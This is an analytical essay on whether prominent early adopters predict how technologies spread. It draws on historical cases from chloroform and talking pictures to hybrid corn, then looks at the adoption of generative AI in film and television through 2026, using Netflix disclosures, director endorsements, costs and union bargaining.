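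In the United States, the most prestigious hospitals were the first to adopt surgical robots. Makarov, Li and colleagues (2016) found that 45.5% of major teaching hospitals acquired one during the early phase, compared with 18.0% of minor teaching hospitals and 8.0% of non-teaching hospitals. Teaching hospitals may simply have had more money and more surgeons who wanted to experiment. Researchers disagree about whether innovations usually start at the centre of a field or at its edge. *Stuck in the Middle* proposes that this depends on the status of the organisations, but its five propositions still need testing.

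The prestige of the American adopters was a poor guide to whether the robots worked. By 2008, researchers had published only 24 studies comparing robotic prostate removal with conventional surgery, and Makarov and colleagues judged that just ten had more than minimal statistical power to detect a real difference. The teaching hospitals had the expertise to test the robots but mostly did not, so smaller hospitals would have been mistaken to treat their adoption as a sign of proven benefit.

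A study presented in 2026 analysed 20 years of data on physicians' use of surgical robots and found that early adopters were also early to abandon them. Physicians who adopted in mid-career were the most likely to keep using them. The researchers interpret early adoption as exploration, encouraged by access to capital, opportunities for exposure and a platform for influencing the profession. Prominent people tend to have all of these.

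Even so, the estimated share of American prostate removals done with a robot rose from about 22% in 2003 to 85% in 2013. Whether a pioneer starts or stops using a technology is therefore not good evidence of whether it will succeed. An endorsement may also be out of date, because journalists report when a famous surgeon starts using a robot but seldom when the same surgeon stops.

Robots have also spread very unevenly across kinds of surgery. Becker's Spine Review's *Why spine robotics adoption has stalled* reports that robot use in spine surgery has been flat since 2020, according to the American Spine Registry. Craig McMains, a surgeon in Indianapolis, told the magazine that the thought leaders had already adopted robots and that cost was holding back the rest. By contrast, Truveta's *Rising use of robotic-assisted surgery in hysterectomy, cholecystectomy, and inguinal hernia repair* (2026)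 found that robotic gallbladder removal increased more than sixfold in the United States between 2018 and 2025. Il Sole 24 Ore, a business newspaper, reports that 30,000 of the 54,700 robotic operations in Italy in 2024 were in urology.

If McMains is right, respected people in spine surgery adopted robots but most of their colleagues still did not. His explanation is one surgeon's opinion, but it fits the stigma model in the earlier section, where reducing stigma does little if the ordinary drawbacks remain. One such drawback here is that surgeons need a hospital to pay for the robot.

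### Stigma among medical innovators

Respected professionals can also attract more stigma than their colleagues. For *Perceptions of impure innovation*, Gill, Naughton and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 people in England and Germany, mostly doctors, who combined clinical work with digital projects such as telemedicine, health informatics and start-ups. Several doctors said colleagues had told them they were no longer real doctors. One English intensive care consultant had thought about giving up digital work "a million times". Another consultant said his son described him as working on computers and his wife as the real doctor.

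Gill and colleagues identify two things that made stigma worse. The first was having a role central to the running of the hospital. Doctors and nurses typically reported more stigma than physiotherapists and pharmacists, because colleagues thought that time away from patients put essential work at risk. The second was working on a project far from one's normal duties. A public health doctor who used large datasets to predict the course of epidemics heard no negative comments, since prediction was already part of that specialty.

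Some doctors responded to the disapproval by earning a strong clinical reputation first. A German doctor said that colleagues would otherwise question both the person and the idea. This is the behaviour that middle-status conformity predicts, since these doctors secured their position before deviating. Others found mentors, did the digital work in the evenings, or left medicine. Doctors who left or kept quiet could not set a visible example, which may partly explain why colleagues see few respected innovators even where interest is high.

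These results only partly contradict the idea that high-status people can safely deviate from norms. Gill and colleagues measured how essential a role was rather than how eminent the person was, and their central group included junior doctors. The interviewees chose to take part and described how they thought colleagues saw them, but nobody interviewed those colleagues. The interviewees were also building digital tools in time that colleagues thought belonged to patients, and a doctor who uses AI to write notes faster might meet less disapproval.

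Gill and colleagues, however, cite research in which radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, accepted new AI systems more readily than radiographers, who take the images and who saw AI as a greater threat to their status. A senior radiologist's endorsement might therefore do little to persuade radiographers, who worry mainly about their own position.

### Whether contested practices spread by imitation

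All these cases assume that people look to others before adopting something disputed. Rossman argues that people can adopt an innovation without checking what their peers do if it clearly belongs to a category they already accept. Otherwise, they look for reassurance in how many others have adopted it. Once enough similar innovations have become popular, people accept the whole category and need less reassurance about the next one. By this argument, a prominent adopter can reassure others most while a practice is still disputed.

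The sociologist David Strang replied that legitimate practices should spread more by imitation, because people talk about them openly and explain why they are good. He argued that people hide illegitimate practices, so nobody can copy them. He cited research by Davis and Greve on two practices that companies adopted when takeovers were common. Poison pills, the more legitimate of the two, make a company harder to buy against its will. They spread faster and through weaker ties than golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover.

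Rossman accepted that secrecy weakens word of mouth but pointed out that people can influence strangers without telling their friends. Someone who is ashamed of installing a dating app for affairs still adds to its download count, which other people see. Employees who hide their AI use from colleagues also add to the tools' published user numbers. People can take reassurance from those numbers that AI use is common, but not that it is acceptable in their own office.

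Zuckerman, who also joined the exchange, thought the two views were compatible. The most legitimate practices need no imitation, as when an audience claps at the end of an anthem. When people do imitate others, they wait for fewer people to join in before clapping than before booing, so attempts to start a boo often fail.

Another reader, Joeri van Hugten, pointed to a study by Delmestri and Wezel of the spread of multiplexes, which are cinemas with many screens. The number of existing cinemas had less effect on that spread in countries where people already saw cinema as a business than in countries where they saw it as an art. This supports Rossman, since imitation mattered less where the underlying idea was familiar. The same could be true of AI in the film industry today. A visual effects company that has sold software-made images for decades probably needs little reassurance about AI,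 while a director who sees film as personal expression may wait to see what many colleagues do.

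## Famous adopters of earlier technologies

Five earlier technologies are old enough, or well enough recorded, to show what happened after the first adopters: chloroform in childbirth, sound in film, digital film cameras, 3D film and hybrid corn. The usual accounts of the first four feature a famous person. For each case, it helps to know who the prominent adopters were, what people objected to, when adoption took off, and whether price, quality, infrastructure or rules changed at the same time.

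### Chloroform in childbirth

On 7 April 1853, the London physician John Snow gave Queen Victoria chloroform for the birth of her eighth child. *Chloroform in Labor Sanctioned by Royal Example*, a notice published that June, predicted that her example would probably remove much of the "professional and popular prejudice" against anaesthesia in labour. McGill University repeats the popular account that opposition "evaporated" once the Queen had agreed to chloroform.

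James Young Simpson, professor of midwifery at Edinburgh, proposed anaesthesia for childbirth in 1847. Nearly every leading obstetrician in Western Europe and the United States replied that it was dangerous and unnecessary in normal deliveries, and many women were afraid of it or thought it unseemly. *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia* (Farr, 1980) found that opponents mostly argued that pain was necessary for survival or useful for diagnosis. Popular accounts stress religious opposition, which Farr considers a myth.

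Simpson was a prominent adopter, but his example persuaded few colleagues. He was one of the best-known physicians in Europe and held the most prestigious chair in his field. *John Snow's Practice of Obstetric Anesthesia* notes that his first paper described only six patients, and that he poured the drug onto a cloth with little attention to the dose. One London physician complained that he took up every new idea indiscriminately. Snow, a labourer's son with no university chair, measured doses, built a vaporiser to control them and published his results. Two writers of popular obstetrics textbooks had opposed anaesthesia in labour but changed their minds after working with him.

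The Queen's physicians also had doubts, and she had no anaesthetic when she gave birth in 1850. Over the next three years they worked with Snow on other patients, then called him to the palace for the 1853 birth. *John Snow's Practice of Obstetric Anesthesia* therefore treats that birth as a sign that Snow's colleagues had already changed their minds. But no record shows what the physicians were thinking, and Prince Albert had been interested in anaesthesia for his wife, so the royal couple may have insisted.

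In Snow's casebooks, the historians Connor and Connor counted 28 obstetric anaesthetics before the royal birth and 66 after it. Snow's practice was growing, so the obstetric share of his cases barely changed, from 1.8% to 2.3%. *John Snow's Practice of Obstetric Anesthesia* compares only the year on either side and finds a clear rise, from 2 of 462 patients to 16 of 487, with more titled women among them. But the year before was unusually quiet. Snow had handled the other 26 earlier cases over the previous three and three-quarter years, about seven a year, so 16 is roughly double his earlier rate. Some of those women may also have chosen Snow because he was the Queen's anaesthetist, and would otherwise have gone to another doctor.

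Connor and Connor found that few newspapers mentioned the Queen's use of chloroform, though the Court Circular informed London's elite. According to *Chloroform and the Queen*, a notice of July 1853, the medical journal *The Lancet* denied that chloroform had made her insensible. *The Lancet* objected to chloroform on safety grounds. The Wood Library-Museum's *The History of Anesthesiology* quotes the journal's warning that chloroform had caused instantaneous deaths.

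Medical opinion changed within about 15 years of Simpson's proposal, but practice hardly did. Few women gave birth in hospital or with a doctor present, so most had no access to an anaesthetic, whatever they or the medical profession thought of it. In *Obstetric Anæsthesia* (1888), the American doctor Dodson still called its use in labour "the exception rather than the rule". The Queen's example may have reduced the stigma, but it did little to increase use.

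### Sound in film

Warner Bros. released *The Jazz Singer* in October 1927, starring Al Jolson, the most popular jazz singer of the day. By March 1929 the *Saturday Evening Post* was describing a premiere where the leaders of the film industry cheered and realised that their business had been radically changed.

*Buying Broadway*, a chapter in a history of the talkies, tests this story against the weekly receipts published in the trade paper *Variety*. The trade journals and the main New York newspapers ignored the opening, and reports of a breakthrough appeared only months later. In its first week the film earned $16.67 per theatre seat, compared with $21.48 for *Don Juan*, which Warner Bros. had released with a recorded score the year before. The 23-week Broadway run was good but not exceptional, and in Chicago a later Warner talkie, *Tenderloin*, earned more. *Variety* relied on unaudited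 estimates from theatre managers, so small differences mean little, but *Buying Broadway* concludes that receipts only just above average would not have persuaded rival studios to convert to sound.

The respected director F. W. Murnau adopted sound in the same season. His *Sunrise* opened in September 1927 with a recorded score and won critical raves. Its weekly takings per seat fell from $18.01 to about $3.24 by the tenth week. Fox kept it on Broadway for 23 weeks anyway, probably because studios used long runs there to sell films to theatres elsewhere. Some studios gave away tickets by the hundred to fill the seats. A theatre owner in another city who took a long run as proof of popularity could easily have been wrong, and a vendor's famous customer can be similarly misleading as evidence of demand.

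Theatres began adopting sound rapidly in the second year after *The Jazz Singer*. The Film Daily (1929) reports that Western Electric, the main supplier, had wired 600 theatres by 27 September 1928. *Exhibition*, another chapter of the same history, gives 5,251 wired theatres on 1 July 1929, a little under a quarter of those in the United States. By 1931 nearly 85% of about 20,000 theatres were wired, according to Macmillan's *Augmenting Images with Sound*. By comparison, an average product in the Bass model reaches only 23% of its eventual users in four years. Sound also spread further than executives at RCA Photophone, which sold sound equipment, had expected. Harvard Business Reports (1930) records that they put the whole market in the United States and Canada at about 12,000 theatres, because they thought smaller ones couldn't afford it.

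Al Jolson may have helped talkies spread, though probably a year later than legend has it. According to The Film Daily, the proof that sound would last came in September 1928, when his second talkie, *The Singing Fool*, opened to nearly full houses. He influenced theatre owners through ticket sales, which they could measure. They objected to the cost and poor sound of talkies, and didn't need reassurance that talkies were respectable. *The Birth of the Talkies* reports an estimate from July 1929 that theatres were doing 30% more business than in 1928.

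Owners also had less and less choice. Studios owned theatre chains and controlled the supply of films, and Albert Warner warned that theatres without sound equipment might have to run sound films silently. In two weeks of March 1929, 313 theatres closed. Closures like these account for part of the 85%, because the loss of silent theatres raised the share of surviving theatres that had sound.

Sound film replaced workers quickly because studios adopted it partly to replace them. Large theatres had been paying for orchestras and stage acts before the film, and the studios wanted that money. In April 1929 the Publix chain, which Paramount owned, began replacing its live acts with short films. Studio executives had been attacking the stage shows in public since at least January 1928. A forecaster could have learned more about the performers' prospects from those attacks than from Jolson's fame.

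### Digital cameras

George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*, shot *Attack of the Clones* (2002) on digital cameras when Hollywood still shot on film. Stephen Follows' *Film vs digital* covers the 100 highest-grossing films in the United States each year, and 2002 is the first year in which any of them were digital. The digital share didn't reach half until 2012. His *When and how the film business went digital* dates the digital majority to 2013. The A.V. Club's *Maybe the war between digital and film isn't a war at all* reports a digital share of 92% for 2017.

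In the Bass model with average coefficients, a product reaches half of its eventual users after about six and a half years. Digital cameras took at least ten years after Lucas's film to reach that point, even though he was one of the most successful directors alive and others, such as Robert Rodriguez, also adopted them early. The change might have taken longer without these directors, but there is no sign in the dates that they sped it up.

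Directors of photography objected mainly to the look of digital images. According to Stephen Follows' *The use of digital vs celluloid film on Hollywood movies*, filmmakers shot 77% of science-fiction films digitally between 2010 and 2015, but only 41% of romances and 33% of war films. One director of photography told Follows that history films used celluloid because it looked softer, and that romances used it because it flattered actors. The differences between genres fit an explanation based on image quality, though science-fiction directors are also the people most likely to follow Lucas.

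Cameras and theatres changed just before the share reached half. Lucas had used Sony's cameras, but Arri, a long-established German camera maker, launched its digital Alexa in 2010, and by 2018 about 80% of the top 100 films used an Arri digital camera. North America had about 330 digital screens at the end of 2005 and more than 16,000 at the end of 2010, according to David Bordwell's website on cinema. Twentieth Century Fox then told theatres that it would stop sending film prints within a year or two, which removed much of the reason to keep using celluloid at any stage.

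Well-known directors also resisted digital cameras, with no visible effect on their spread. In 2015, the *Star Wars* series returned to celluloid for *The Force Awakens*, and Quentin Tarantino shot *The Hateful Eight* on it. In 2017, 92% of the top films were shot digitally.

### 3D film

Theatres needed digital projectors to show James Cameron's *Avatar* in 3D, and its release in December 2009 was one reason they bought them. The 3D share of box office takings in the United States and Canada rose from 2% in 2008 to 10% in 2009 and 21% in 2010, according to the *2016 Theatrical Market Statistics Report* (2017) from the MPAA, the American studios' trade association. Part of this rise came from ticket sales for *Avatar*, but other studios also released many more 3D films, and theatres spent heavily on equipment. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a famous adopter causing a fast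 rise.

When Martin Scorsese released *Hugo* in late 2011, 3D's share for that year was already down to 18%. It was 14% in 2016, and 12% in 2017, according to TheWrap's *'Ant-Man and the Wasp' Is Latest Proof 3D Films May Have Lost*. In the UK, 3D releases took more than a quarter of the box office in 2010 and 3.6% in 2023, according to Stephen Follows' *How are 3D movies performing at the box office*.

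3D had respected adopters. Kristin Thompson, a long-standing sceptic of the format, lists Alfonso Cuarón, Steven Spielberg and Jean-Luc Godard among the directors who used it after Scorsese (*3D in 2019*, 2019). She thinks that Cuarón's *Gravity* and Godard's *Adieu au langage* have to be seen in 3D, and her opinion of the format rose as its audience shrank. Great directors could answer the complaint that 3D was a gimmick, but they could not fix the other things audiences disliked. Tickets cost more, the glasses gave some people headaches, the picture was often dimmer, and studios had converted some early films badly.

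One small-town theatre owner told Thompson that a $2 surcharge for 3D left a family of four with $8 less to spend on snacks, while part of the surcharge went to the 3D company and the distributor. Large-format tickets also cost more, but owners kept more of the money and audiences were more willing to pay.

People chose 2D even when 3D was also available. TheWrap's *How Disney Blockbusters Boost a Fizzling 3D Format* reports that 3D screenings brought in 59% of the worldwide takings of 3D releases in 2012 and about 34% in 2018. In the summer of 2018, Thompson's local multiplex was showing *Incredibles 2* 17 times a day in 2D and once in 3D, at eight in the morning, and she was the only person at the 3D screening she attended.

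Counting 3D screens would have misled a forecaster about audience demand. The number of 3D screens in the United States and Canada rose from 14,734 in 2012 to 16,745 in 2016, according to the MPAA, while annual 3D takings fell from $1.8 billion to $1.6 billion. Counting the AI licences that firms buy could be similarly misleading if staff stop using them.

The history of 3D and the opinions of ordinary viewers were better guides to its future than the directors were. 3D had already boomed and collapsed in the 1950s and again, on a smaller scale, in the 1980s. A couple of years after *Avatar*, YouGov surveyed almost 3,000 British people. Fewer than a quarter thought 3D improved a trip to the cinema, and only 17% disagreed that it was a phase that would pass. The decline was slower in Asia, where 78% of digital screens could show 3D in 2016, but Screen Daily reports that 3D takings fell in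 every region in 2018, by 20% overall.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing inbred lines of the plant, and farmers have to buy it again each year because they can't save and replant their own. American farmers planted it on about 0.1% of their corn acreage in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960. No celebrated farmer had to plant it first. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, made its spread the standard example in the economics of diffusion by comparing regions. For each one he fitted a logistic curve,

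P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where P is the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in year t. K is the ceiling, a fixes the starting date, and b is the speed. Going from 12% to 88% of the ceiling takes about 4/b years. The Bass model produces the same curve when outside influence is zero and b equals the imitation coefficient q, so the average q of 0.38 would mean about ten and a half years. In Iowa the share rose from 0.7% in 1933 to 99.5% in 1943, which implies a b of about 1 and only four years.

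Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explains all three parameters largely by profit. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell most. Parts of Iowa reached 10% hybrid corn in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia got there only after 1948. Once hybrids were available, farmers switched faster where they gained more. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn everywhere, so a 15% increase added nine bushels an acre for a farmer harvesting 60 but only three for one harvesting 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where hybrids often weren't profitable, the share levelled off at 30 to 60%.

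Griliches used the date when a region reached 10% adoption as the date when good seed became available there, which risks being circular. He checked it against the year when hybrids first clearly outyielded ordinary corn in local trials, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.93. He accepted that education, personality and status could explain which farmer in a district adopted first, but thought they varied too little between regions to explain why Iowa was ahead of Alabama. He also admitted that the effects of land and of farmers' characteristics were hard to separate, because poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together.

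Hybrid corn had a famous promoter in Henry A. Wallace, who founded the company that became Pioneer Hi-Bred and was United States Secretary of Agriculture when use of the seed spread rapidly. He kept a financial interest in the company while in office. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption*, argues that hybrids had no unambiguous economic advantage by 1936, even though they nearly always yielded more in Iowa's trials. He thinks a propaganda campaign by Wallace's department better explains adoption before 1937.

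Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, gives more weight to the drought in explaining later adoption. One experimental hybrid survived it well, sales then rose, and seed companies spent the money on research that produced better varieties for normal years. If he is right, early buyers mattered because they paid for improvements, regardless of what their neighbours thought of them.

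Griliches and Sutch disagree mainly about the first few years in the Corn Belt. A campaign run from Washington could have persuaded some early buyers in Iowa, but it can't easily explain why Alabama was more than a decade behind. Wallace was also selling the seed, so his role was closer to a vendor's advertising than to a respected farmer's example.

### The failures people forget

Each of these stories became simpler as people retold it. A popular history from 1943, quoted in the talkies history's *Introduction*, claimed that *The Jazz Singer* "consigned the silent picture to the scrap heap". In TheWrap's *Hollywood Needs AI*, the producer Michael Shamberg writes that talkies changed the business overnight and offers them as a precedent for AI filmmaking. Jenkins (2026) notes in *Pioneer Turns 100* that people often remember Wallace first among the pioneers of hybrid corn, though he neither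 invented it nor sold the first commercial seed. In such cases the technology's success helped make the adopter famous as its pioneer. Few people mention that *Sunrise* was a sound film or that Simpson failed to convince his colleagues.

Selective memory of this kind makes famous adopters look like better predictors than they are. Suppose that 10 of 40 new technologies spread and 30 failed, and that famous people backed 8 of the successes and 18 of the failures. Among the successes, 80% had a famous backer. But only 8 of the 26 technologies with famous backers spread (31%), compared with 2 of the 14 without (14%). A famous backer is a useful sign here, but most technologies with one still fail. If people remember every success but only a third of the backed failures, they will put the success rate at 57%. If famous people had instead backed 24 of the 30 failures, a famous backer would not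 help predict success at all, but 80% of the successes would still have had one.

A fair test would list the technologies that an industry's trade press was discussing at a given date, record which ones had prominent adopters before anyone knew the outcome, and then count how many in each group spread. The five cases here can't replace that test, because they are known for their outcomes or their celebrities. Within film, though, they cast doubt on counting famous names to predict spread, since 3D attracted at least as distinguished a group of directors as digital cameras did in their early years.

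| Case | Prominent adopter | Uptake | What else changed | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroform in childbirth | Queen Victoria, 1853 | Still the exception in the US in 1888 | Safer technique; few births with a doctor present | Opinion can change while practice hardly does | Whether the Queen or Snow changed opinion |
| Sound in film | Al Jolson, 1927 | Under 25% of US theatres in July 1929; nearly 85% by 1931 | Better equipment; studios controlled the supply of films | Later accounts can exaggerate one adopter's role | How fast sound would have spread without Jolson's hits |
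| Digital cameras | George Lucas, 2002 | Half of top 100 films by 2012 or 2013; 92% in 2017 | Better cameras; digital projection | A famous start can precede a slow decade | Whether the change would have been slower without Lucas |
| 3D film | James Cameron, 2009; Martin Scorsese, 2011 | 21% of US and Canadian box office in 2010; 12% in 2017 | Surcharges; competition from large-format screens | A famous adopter can start a boom that fades | How often famous adopters back failures |
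| Hybrid corn | None among farmers; Henry Wallace promoted it | 0.1% of US corn acreage in 1933; 96.3% in 1960 | Local varieties; drought; better yields | Profit can explain much of the difference between regions | Whether Wallace's campaign sped up the first few years |

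## Film: famous directors, studio use and audience opinion since 2025

The same test can be run on AI in film because dated evidence exists for each part of the claim. Directors announce their choices in interviews, Netflix has told its shareholders roughly how many of its productions use generative AI, and pollsters have asked audiences what they think. The table lists the three kinds of evidence separately to make the order of events easy to check.

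| Date | Prominent people | Studio use | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | David Fincher describes repairing shots in *Se7en* with AI | | Viewers attack *The Brutalist* for using AI; new Oscar rules treat AI neutrally |
| May 2025 | Darren Aronofsky launches an AI film venture with Google DeepMind | | |
| July 2025 | | Netflix reports its first AI footage in a finished series | |
| October 2025 | Guillermo del Toro says he would "rather die" than use generative AI | Netflix names two more titles, having issued rules for productions | |
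| March 2026 | Ben Affleck sells his AI start-up; Steven Spielberg softens his line | Netflix buys Affleck's company; Amazon describes its own AI use | Actors' union bargains over AI |
| April and May 2026 | Steven Soderbergh plans "a lot of AI"; del Toro attacks AI at Cannes | | Critics pan Soderbergh's AI-assisted documentary |
| June 2026 | Martin Scorsese announces his role at Black Forest Labs | | |
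| July 2026 | George Lucas calls AI the future; Christopher Nolan praises scepticism | Netflix counts about 300 titles so far that year | |
| August and September 2026 | Eli Roth faces criticism for AI scenes in *Ice Cream Man* | A filmmaker describes secret AI work on a Hollywood film | 55% of Americans tell Gallup that AI makes art worse |
| October and November 2026 | Fincher defends using AI | | Viewers attack AI in Fincher's new film; two polls find young people wary |

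### Famous supporters and opponents

Several of the supporters have a financial interest in AI. Aronofsky, who directed *Black Swan*, runs the AI film studio Primordial Soup. Affleck founded InterPositive, which makes AI tools for post-production, the editing and effects work done after shooting. Netflix bought it in March 2026, reportedly for up to $600 million (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). Scorsese is a partner in and adviser to Black Forest Labs, a start-up that makes AI image generators. Cameron joined the board of Stability AI, another image-generation company, in September 2024. All four may believe what they say, but they had reason to promote AI even if their colleagues had not become more tolerant of it, so their support is weak evidence that the stigma had already fallen.

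Scorsese made his deal in 2025 but spoke about it only in June 2026, NDTV reports. He wants AI for storyboards, the drawings that show a crew how a scene should look. He has drawn his own for 70 years, and he said the tool let him share what he was picturing and move faster. Many other directors hire storyboard artists, so if they copied him they would be replacing a colleague's work and could be accused of disloyalty, a charge he mostly avoids.

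Lucas told an interviewer that AI makes films much easier to make and that nobody can stop it. The same month, Nolan said he was pleased that people his children's age dismiss AI videos as "slop". Neither position is surprising. Nolan avoids computer-generated images where he can and shoots on celluloid, as Dunn (2026) points out in *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies*, while Lucas was the best-known early user of digital cameras. Fincher and Soderbergh have also long been quick to take up new technology, according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations* (2026). If surprising adopters are more informative, a forecaster should give support from Lucas, Fincher and Soderbergh little weight.

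Spielberg's remarks are a little more informative because he had been uneasy about AI. In March 2026 he said that he opposed it if it replaced a creative person but saw its value "in many disciplines", according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement*. Cameron similarly accepts generative AI for visual effects but finds the idea of AI-generated performances "horrifying". Among celebrated Indian directors, Anurag Kashyap and Vikramaditya Motwane have criticised putting AI ahead of human artists, while Shekhar Kapur expects AI actors to become mainstream.

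Famous opponents have had no visible effect on the studios. While promoting *Frankenstein*, which he had made for Netflix, del Toro said he would rather die than use generative AI. Over the following nine months, Netflix bought Affleck's start-up and reported AI use in hundreds of titles. If a celebrated director's refusal did so little to slow Netflix, another director's approval probably did little to speed it up.

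### What Netflix has counted

In July 2025 Netflix told investors that the finished episodes of *The Eternaut*, an Argentine series, contained AI-generated footage, a first for a Netflix original. According to *NFLX (2025 - Q2)*, a summary of that earnings call, AI made a complex effects sequence ten times faster to produce and lowered the cost enough to allow a shot the production could not otherwise have afforded. The news caused some unease. According to Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings*, Netflix then published guidelines and a risk assessment for productions, and asked them to flag early any AI material that the public would see.

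That October, Netflix's *Q3 25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) named two more titles. The makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* had used generative AI, along with other techniques, to make characters look younger in a flashback. The producers of *Billionaires' Bunker*, a Spanish series, had used it before filming to explore costumes and sets. By 16 July 2026, "roughly 300" titles had used generative AI that year alone, mostly in post-production, according to Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

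Netflix's figures of one title in 2025 and about 300 in 2026 measure different things. The 2025 announcement concerned footage that viewers saw. The 2026 figure covers "GenAI workflows" at any stage from concept to delivery, and Netflix has published no rule for what counts. A series whose designer tried out some costumes with an image generator might qualify, as might one with AI battle scenes in every episode. If 150 titles had used AI at some stage by July 2025 but only one had shown it on screen, the disclosed number would have risen 300-fold in a year while actual use only doubled.

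Netflix also doesn't say how many titles it has in production, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share the 300 represent. The phrase "in 2026" is ambiguous too, because the figure might cover titles that crews worked on that year or titles released that year.

The company had reasons to count generously. It was writing to investors whose shares fell by as much as 9% that evening, and it presented AI as a way to make better programmes more quickly and cheaply. Film crews often have the opposite incentive and keep quiet about using AI. The figure is still the best available evidence that use grew quickly, because the company was describing work on productions it pays for, but it is much better evidence of wide use than of the rate of growth.

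### Whether the endorsements came early enough

Scorsese's announcement came too late to explain most of the 300 productions in Netflix's figure, which covers 1 January to 16 July 2026. Even if he had spoken on 1 June, only 46 of those 197 days would have come afterwards. If productions began using AI at a steady rate, about 70 of the 300 began after that date. If the rate rose evenly from zero at New Year, about 124 did. Both estimates overstate his possible influence because they count every production that started using AI after he spoke, and many of these had probably already budgeted for the tools and hired people to use them. If the 300 are titles released in 2026, the work happened earlier and he could have influenced even fewer.

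He could have persuaded colleagues privately after making the deal in 2025, but the wider industry had no public example from him to follow until June 2026.

Aronofsky's venture came early enough to have influenced the titles of 2026, but not the first titles to use AI. *The Eternaut* reached viewers in April 2025, the month before he announced the venture. *Billionaires' Bunker* was streaming by that autumn and had used AI before filming, so its producers had probably also decided to use it before his announcement. Cameron's seat at Stability AI and Fincher's work on *Se7en* came earlier, but Fincher was restoring a 30-year-old film. TheWrap's *David Fincher Details How He Embraced AI to Enhance ‘Se7en’ 4K Remaster* describes how AI helped with shots that had always been out of focus. In the winter before Aronofsky's announcement, the AI story that most people in the industry heard was the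 backlash against *The Brutalist*, which would have discouraged them from using AI.

The kinds of use don't match well either. Scorsese endorsed AI storyboards, which are part of planning a film, while most of the Netflix work took place after shooting. Of the six titles Netflix had singled out by July 2026, two were American, and the others came from Argentina, Spain, India and Brazil. Netflix may have chosen these examples to show its reach, but a company that changes its rules and offers new tools affects productions in all these countries at once. An American director's example probably carries less weight in São Paulo or Mumbai than in Los Angeles.

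Affleck is the prominent person most likely to have increased the use of AI directly, mainly by supplying tools. Fincher was already using InterPositive's software by March 2026, according to a Bloomberg report described in *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026). But in July Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told analysts that it was still "early days" for results from the purchase, so InterPositive probably accounts for few of the 300 titles. Affleck's fame may also have made the company more valuable to Netflix. TheWrap suggests that the technology lets Netflix present itself as a responsible home for AI in Hollywood, where the subject is sensitive, and having a well-known director behind it should help. If so, Netflix was paying partly for respectability, but we can't tell from the reported $600 million price how much was for the software.

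### Cost, policy and contracts

Cost fits the dates of adoption better than any endorsement does, because there was already a cost argument for the first AI footage in a Netflix series. In July 2026 Sarandos gave another example, the five-part documentary *The American Experiment*. He said its 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage took half the time and half the money of earlier methods.

These savings may be modest for a whole production. If the five episodes run for about an hour each, 17 minutes is 6% of the series. Halving the cost of those minutes would save about 3% of the budget if every minute cost the same, or about 12% if each of them cost five times as much as a minute of the rest. Sarandos also told analysts that many productions would have left such shots out for lack of money or time, IBC reports, so in those cases AI added shots but saved no money.

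Netflix had good reason to want cheaper effects. Gerut reports that its spending on content could reach $20 billion in 2026, up from $17.1 billion in 2025, while its revenue growth slowed from 16% in the first quarter to 13% in the second. Amazon's studios, which faced similar costs, also turned to AI. Albert Cheng, who runs their AI work, told Axios that crews could see near-final images on the day they shot a scene, and that his studio could make five films for what it would typically spend on one. Neither company has published accounts that would let anyone check such claims, and executives rarely criticize a technology they have invested in.

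Cost also matters to filmmakers on smaller budgets. *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival* (Angelo, 2026) reports that producers asked Mike Bennion, a British filmmaker, to use AI on a Hollywood film that had run short of money. Bennion said he would not be a filmmaker today without the tools. He and the producers turned to AI because it was cheap, without needing a famous director to make it respectable.

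Studio policy and union contracts also help to explain where AI use grew. Cheng said that Amazon would always use human writers, actors and directors, partly because it can claim copyright only if people contribute to every part of the creative process. Under the 2023 union contracts, studios can't require writers to use AI and generally need an actor's consent to create a digital replica. Neither the writers' nor the actors' union represents visual effects artists, and Netflix reports using AI most in post-production. A studio that wanted to avoid legal and labour disputes would have started there regardless of what directors thought.

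The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, began new talks with the studios in February 2026, and AI was central to them. TheWrap reports that the union could not stop studios from using AI-generated actors and proposed a fee for each use, which would remove some of the saving. In the stigma model, such a fee raises the ordinary cost of AI but does not change its stigma, so approval from famous directors would not lower that cost.

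The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which runs the Oscars, also acted before most of the endorsements. It announced in April 2025 that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination, though voters should consider how central humans were to the work. The month before, Adrien Brody had won best actor for *The Brutalist*, whose makers had used AI to improve his accent. Producers worried about prizes therefore had some reassurance before Aronofsky's venture existed.

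Prominent directors and studios were probably both responding to image and video tools, which became much better during 2025. Scorsese found them good enough for storyboards in the same year that Netflix found them good enough for finished shots. Scorsese's announcement was an accurate sign of wider use, but it came about eight months after Netflix issued rules for AI on its productions, which was an earlier sign.

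### Whether directors made AI easier to admit

Directors may have had more effect on whether filmmakers disclose using AI than on whether they use it. Brady Corbet, who directed *The Brutalist*, issued a statement defending himself after an online revolt over the film's use of AI on its actors' accents and on architectural drawings. In 2026 Affleck, Danny Boyle and Ava DuVernay, all Oscar winners or nominees, acknowledged using AI on new films. The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), an Agence France-Presse article from that July, reported that Hollywood was weaving AI into its productions "more and more openly". Catherine Hardwicke, who directed *Twilight*, told Angelo in September that every director she had spoken to in recent months, including some very big names, was curious about AI.

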